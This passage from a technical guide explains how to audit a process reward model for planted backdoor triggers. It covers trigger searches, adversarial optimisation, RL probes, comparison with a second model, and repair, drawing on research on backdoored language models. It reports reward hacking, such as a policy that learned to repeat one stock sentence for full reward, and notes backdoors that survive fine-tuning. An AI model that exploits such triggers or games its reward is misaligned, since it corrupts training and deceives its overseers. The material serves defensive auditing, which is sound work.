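| Rewording | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Longer wording | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| False assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
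| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |

A rise of 0.69 is nearly 14 times the Skywork PRM's standard deviation for rewording, so the trigger phrase would stand out at once. A single large jump can still have other causes, and Tiwari and colleagues inspected by hand every pair that differed by more than 0.5. Averaging over many steps is safer because, if a phrase has no effect and the standard deviation is 0.05, the average over 100 steps has a standard error of 0.005.

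The auditor can use the lower rows to choose which flawed steps to use. A false assumption lowered a solution's score by only 0.15 on the Skywork PRM, so many such steps already score well and a trigger could add little. Changed numbers leave more room for a trigger to raise the score on both PRMs. The swapped-question result is less clear, because the paper's text describes Skywork as better than Qwen at detecting a swap, but Qwen does better on these averages.

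The auditor should read each step's score rather than a single score for the whole solution. Tiwari and colleagues scored solutions by the minimum step score for Qwen and the last step's score for Skywork, and either rule can hide a trigger in the middle of a solution. The scores of later steps will show whether the trigger's effect carries over to them. Putting the same phrases into sound steps tests for the reverse attack, in which the trigger lowers the score.

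Testing for a planted trigger is difficult because the tester has to guess the phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried about 24,000 single tokens on roughly 150 prompts each, or 3.6 million token-prompt combinations per model. Trying every pair of those tokens on as many prompts would take 86 billion combinations.

The auditor can test a shorter list because a phrase that the policy never writes does no harm. If the auditor samples 10,000 ten-step solutions from the policy, a phrase that occurs in 1 in 10,000 steps will appear about ten times. The auditor can count every sequence of two to six words in those samples and test the ones that recur. If the PRM's training data are available, the auditor can also add any phrase for which the flawed steps containing it nearly always have positive labels. Any hit needs a second test on new steps, since about 32 of 24,000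 harmless phrases would exceed three standard errors by chance.

The guessed trigger may not have to be exact. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several language models and then tried random subsets of its tokens. A single token activated the backdoor about half the time in a small Gemma model, and in Llama-3.1-8B, three or more tokens often activated it. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers. An attacker can make partial triggers less effective by including near misses in the training data. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested one such backdoor, SHIP, whose designers trained it to respond only to four words in the right order.

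### Searching for text that raises scores

An optimiser can look for the phrase instead. Tiwari and colleagues' search maximises

(average PRM score of flawed solutions with the added text) − λ × Ω.

At each position in the added text, the search keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ω is the total entropy of those probabilities, which falls to zero when every position has all its probability on one token. Over 1,000 rounds, λ rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, so the search can blend tokens at first but has to end with a single token at each position.

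The team optimised strings on eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems and tested them on eight from AIME 2025. The table gives the average scores on the 2025 problems.

| PRM | No added text | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

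The strings that worked on the small Skywork PRM consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to the minimum rule, under which raising one step's score doesn't help if another's falls. However, the larger Skywork PRM's scores hardly changed either, even though it used the last step's score rather than the minimum. The Qwen strings also came before the solution instead of after it. Model size, string position or a weak search could therefore explain the result as well as the minimum rule could, and eight test solutions are too few to distinguish these explanations.

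An auditor looking for a step-level trigger should insert candidate text into the flawed step and search for text that maximises that step's own score. Limiting the text to about ten tokens would also help, because a policy is very unlikely to write a particular 100-token string.

Gradient search has done poorly at finding planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows the attacker's aim, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Gradient methods never recovered a trigger and instead found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it contains a backdoor.

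Ranking single tokens by their effect worked better. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the team had put the trigger on the candidate list, so the result measures how well a defender can recognise a trigger after guessing it.

The models in *ToxScreen* that are most like a PRM are safety classifiers, which label a prompt "safe" or "unsafe". In three of them, the trigger made the model label 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts safe, and no token stood out this way in the matching clean models. In a fourth, based on Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens also changed the label, so the trigger's high rank was not evidence of a backdoor. In a fifth, the trigger ranked only 23rd.

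A companion post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues reports that a scan of the model's internals was more successful, recovering 42% of triggers. The scan measures how much a token weakens the link between a behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, and the weights that normally produce it. Planted triggers tend to bypass those weights, while most jailbreaks weaken the link less. Adapting the scan to a PRM would require an equivalent internal measure of how strongly the PRM marks a step as wrong.

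### Recovering a trigger when the output is a score

A PRM should in some ways be easier to search for triggers than a chatbot, because we already know the backdoor's action, which is to make a score too high or too low. Qin, Hua and colleagues define trigger reconstruction as recovering a backdoor's triggers when its action is known. The companion post argues that defence is impossible without knowing the action, because every language model contains countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as replying in Spanish when told to.

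A discriminative PRM's output is also much simpler than a language model's. Shen, Cheng and colleagues note in *BAIT* that classifiers have a finite set of outputs, while a language model's possible outputs multiply with every extra token. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that reconstruction methods can work on classifiers with few classes but struggle with large vocabularies. A discriminative PRM produces a score in one pass, and no second model has to judge whether the attack succeeded.

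However, one of the better methods, the scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, can't be used on a PRM that outputs only numbers, because it needs text generated by the model. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model with the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, collects 510 outputs, and extracts strings that recur in them. It then looks for strings that change the model's attention and make its output more predictable, and tests the ten best candidates.

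The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of the 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on the clean models in the fixed-sentence task. An auditor could try the same approach on a generative PRM's critiques, but a discriminative PRM doesn't write text, and its training never rewarded it for reproducing the solutions it read.

### Training a small policy on the PRM alone

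A short reinforcement learning run can reveal which phrases a policy would learn to exploit. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME 2024 problems, using each of two PRMs for the reward. The small Skywork PRM came to give rewards above 0.8 to solutions that were almost all wrong. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

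The low accuracy is not strong evidence by itself, because so small a model could hardly solve any of these problems before training. A second experiment was more informative. The team took the Skywork-trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. The 43% of the gain that the team attributes to style comes from these averages:

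(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%.

Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only about 0.02, so rewording alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.169. The same test would expose a policy that had learned to use a planted phrase, since rewording would usually remove the phrase.

To identify the phrase, the auditor can save samples every few updates and list the word sequences whose log-odds have grown most. The auditor would then rule out sequences that also become more common in a control run rewarded for correct answers, since those come from reinforcement learning in general, and insert the rest into flawed steps to see whether the scores rise. The sentence that the Qwen PRM rewarded contains no error, so its high score as a separate step is consistent with a PRM that only penalizes mistakes. If adding it to step 3 of the coat problem also raised that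 step's score, it would be behaving like a trigger.

A training run can miss a rare trigger even after the policy has written it. Shen and colleagues trained backdoored language models to name their own triggers, rewarding short suggestions that activated the backdoor on test prompts. In one run, the model suggested the right trigger 13 times and earned more than half the maximum reward each time, but training still settled on weaker suggestions with a reward of around 0.3. They fixed this by storing high-reward suggestions and substituting them for 10% of new samples. An auditor could do the same with flawed steps that the reward model scores unusually high.

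Training can also miss the trigger if the policy finds an easier exploit first. The policy trained on the Qwen PRM might have collapsed into repeating its stock sentence before a rare phrase could become common in its outputs. The auditor should give each known exploit zero reward and restart training, preferably with a policy from the same family as the one the developer plans to train.

### Comparing the PRM with an independent one

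A planted phrase should raise scores on the backdoored PRM but have little effect on a PRM with different training data. For each candidate, the auditor can insert the phrase into the same flawed steps and calculate

(average change on the PRM being tested) − (average change on the other PRM).

If the phrase adds 0.69 to a step's score on one PRM and 0.02 on the other, the difference is 0.67. We compare changes instead of raw scores because two PRMs often score the same untouched step differently.

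The comparison can also guide a search. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, Adv-RM, which trains a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly while others disagree. This method would direct the search towards text that only the tested PRM overrates, and away from weaknesses common to all the models.

The existing evidence on combining two graders comes from EST-PRM, in which Shihab and colleagues paired the *Math-Shepherd* PRM with Llama-3-8B as a second critic. Their detector took the lower of the two scores after an edit and flagged the solution if that score exceeded the PRM's original score by more than a tenth. It caught 19% of padded solutions and 34% of reordered ones, and wrongly flagged 5% to 6% of honest ones. Its AUROC was 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

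This detector would work badly on a planted trigger. If the phrase raised the PRM's score for step 3 from 0.3 to 0.99 but the critic still gave 0.3, the lower score would be 0.3 and the detector would not flag the step. Using the lower score as the reward would protect the policy in that case, but to detect the trigger, an auditor should look for a large gap between the two scores. Shihab and colleagues also tried flagging scores outside the range seen on honest solutions, which caught almost nothing. That method would probably miss a trigger too, because 0.99 is a normal score for a sound step.

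The second PRM has to be trained independently of the first. If both share a public training dataset, base model or labelling model, the phrase could raise both scores, and the difference between them would be close to zero.

### Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary bias

Each of these tests will give some positive results even on a PRM with no planted trigger. EST-PRM found that scores can rise when a solution expresses confidence or when its steps are reordered without breaking the logic. Reordering raised the score by more than a tenth in 32.8% of solutions on the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, 30.2% on a Skywork PRM and 21.5% on the Qwen PRM. On *Math-Shepherd*, reordering also lowered the correlation between score and correctness from 0.381 to about 0.23, while neutral filler lowered it by only 0.012.

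Formatting may explain some of these effects. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) broke down the internal activity of a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM into separate features. Of the reasoning features they analysed, 80% responded to whitespace, punctuation or unusual characters instead of mathematical content. This doesn't mean that formatting determines 80% of the score, but an inserted phrase does need a control with the same punctuation and line breaks. The paper also found that PRMs helped ordinary mathematical models but not reasoning models, whose solutions are written in a different style. An audit should therefore use solutions from the kind of model the PRM will score.

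An automated search can produce even more striking false leads. In the gibberish experiments, Zhang and colleagues attacked a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark and had no known poisoning. They trained a language model to produce meaningless strings that scored highly on this reward model. The strings averaged 43.78, compared with 17.48 for answers from GPT-5, and all 800 outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.42, so being strange was not enough to earn a high score.

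Some patterns suggest that a phrase was planted. If a PRM gives higher scores to confident wording in general, the effect should extend to close variants such as "clearly" and "it is easy to see", whereas a planted phrase may work in only one form. A planted phrase should also have a similar effect on many kinds of error and no effect on an independent PRM. But these signs can mislead. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor trained on descriptions of Joe Biden was also triggered by the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. An attacker could also choose a phrase that already raises scores slightly in clean PRMs.

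The phrase's origin matters little in deciding whether to use the PRM. If a few words raise the score of a wrong step by 0.69, a policy can learn to exploit them even if nobody planted them. The origin matters more for what the developer does next, because evidence of planting casts doubt on everything else from the same supplier.

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose the auditor collects 100,000 flawed steps from the policy, with reliable labels, and none receives a suspiciously high score. With 95% confidence, the trigger is active in at most about 3 in 100,000 such steps. But a training run of 500 updates, each with 512 ten-step solutions, produces 2.56 million steps. If three in ten are flawed, up to about 23 of the flawed steps could still contain an active trigger, and training could then make the phrase more common.

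The limit also applies only to the policy that wrote the samples. A new policy may use the phrase more often, and someone who can edit a solution can insert it deliberately. If an audit tests a list of phrases and finds nothing, the result covers only those phrases in the positions and problems tested.

Some backdoors have no trigger phrase. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses input length as its trigger, so inserting words would reveal it only if the total length happened to be right. A backdoor could also require both a phrase and a certain topic or step number. The auditor also can't rely on a backdoored model looking unusual on ordinary inputs. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match a clean copy whenever the trigger was absent. This mostly kept refusal-disabling backdoors from forming, but backdoors that made responses negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model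 that the training had ruined.

### Repairing or replacing the PRM

The most dependable repair is to remove the poisoned examples and retrain from a base model that the developer trusts. Adding correct examples without removing the poisoned ones is less efficient. The model fits its training data best when its score for flawed steps containing the phrase equals the share of those steps labelled good. With 750 poisoned steps, lowering that score to 0.1 would therefore take 6,750 correctly labelled ones. Removing the poisoned steps makes most of these additions unnecessary, but the developer has to know which steps to remove.

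A developer who has only the weights can fine-tune the PRM on flawed steps that contain the phrase, labeled 0. Shen and colleagues' results for language models show how much this kind of repair depends on finding the right trigger. They added about 1,000 corrective examples to the original poisoned data and retrained. The table gives the attack's success rate when the trigger was present.

| What the backdoor did | Before repair | Repair with triggers from gradient search | Repair with triggers the model had learned to name |
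|---|---|---|---|
| Answered harmful requests | 79.4% | 73.9% | 4.7% |
| Answered harmful requests, planted using harmless examples | 67.3% | 49.4% | 5.1% |
| Ignored limits set by the system prompt | 85.4% | 69.7% | 4.9% |
| Wrote gibberish | 100% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Wrote insecure code | 53.6% | 36.4% | 0% |

These repairs worked better than that calculation suggests. The data for the first backdoor contained roughly equal numbers of poisoned and corrective examples, which would imply a success rate near 50%. Part of the improvement may have come from general caution, because the model also answered fewer harmful requests without the trigger. In a PRM, the equivalent would be lower scores for sound steps, so the developer should recheck accuracy on clean solutions. Repairing the Qwen PRM only partly fixed its padding exploits, which is another reason to repeat the search afterwards. Bullwinkel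 and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against known attacks made a backdoor harder to detect.

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data is less reliable. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three models that write software. Its success rate fell from 100% to between 7% and 20% after 3,000 updates on clean examples. A further 150 updates of reinforcement learning changed these rates by at most one percentage point. When the researchers prepared one of the models to withstand later training, the backdoor still worked 76% of the time at the end.

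In other experiments, clean training also weakened backdoors without reliably removing them. The length-based backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that training methods designed to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills can also preserve its backdoor.

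A weakened trigger could still matter in a search. In the earlier example of a greedy search with 160 candidate steps, the chance of meeting the phrase was 80%. If the trigger now worked only one time in five, the chance of it working at least once would still be 27%. But these experiments measured the actions of language models, and fine-tuning a PRM might instead leave the trigger working every time with a smaller score increase.

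Replacing the PRM is simplest when a suitable independent one exists, and it doesn't require identifying the trigger. The developer still has to trace what the old PRM influenced, including smaller PRMs trained on its labels and any solutions it selected as training data. Policies trained with the old PRM may keep writing the trigger phrase. This is harmless if the new PRM ignores the phrase, so the developer should include phrases the old policy often writes in the new PRM's insertion test.
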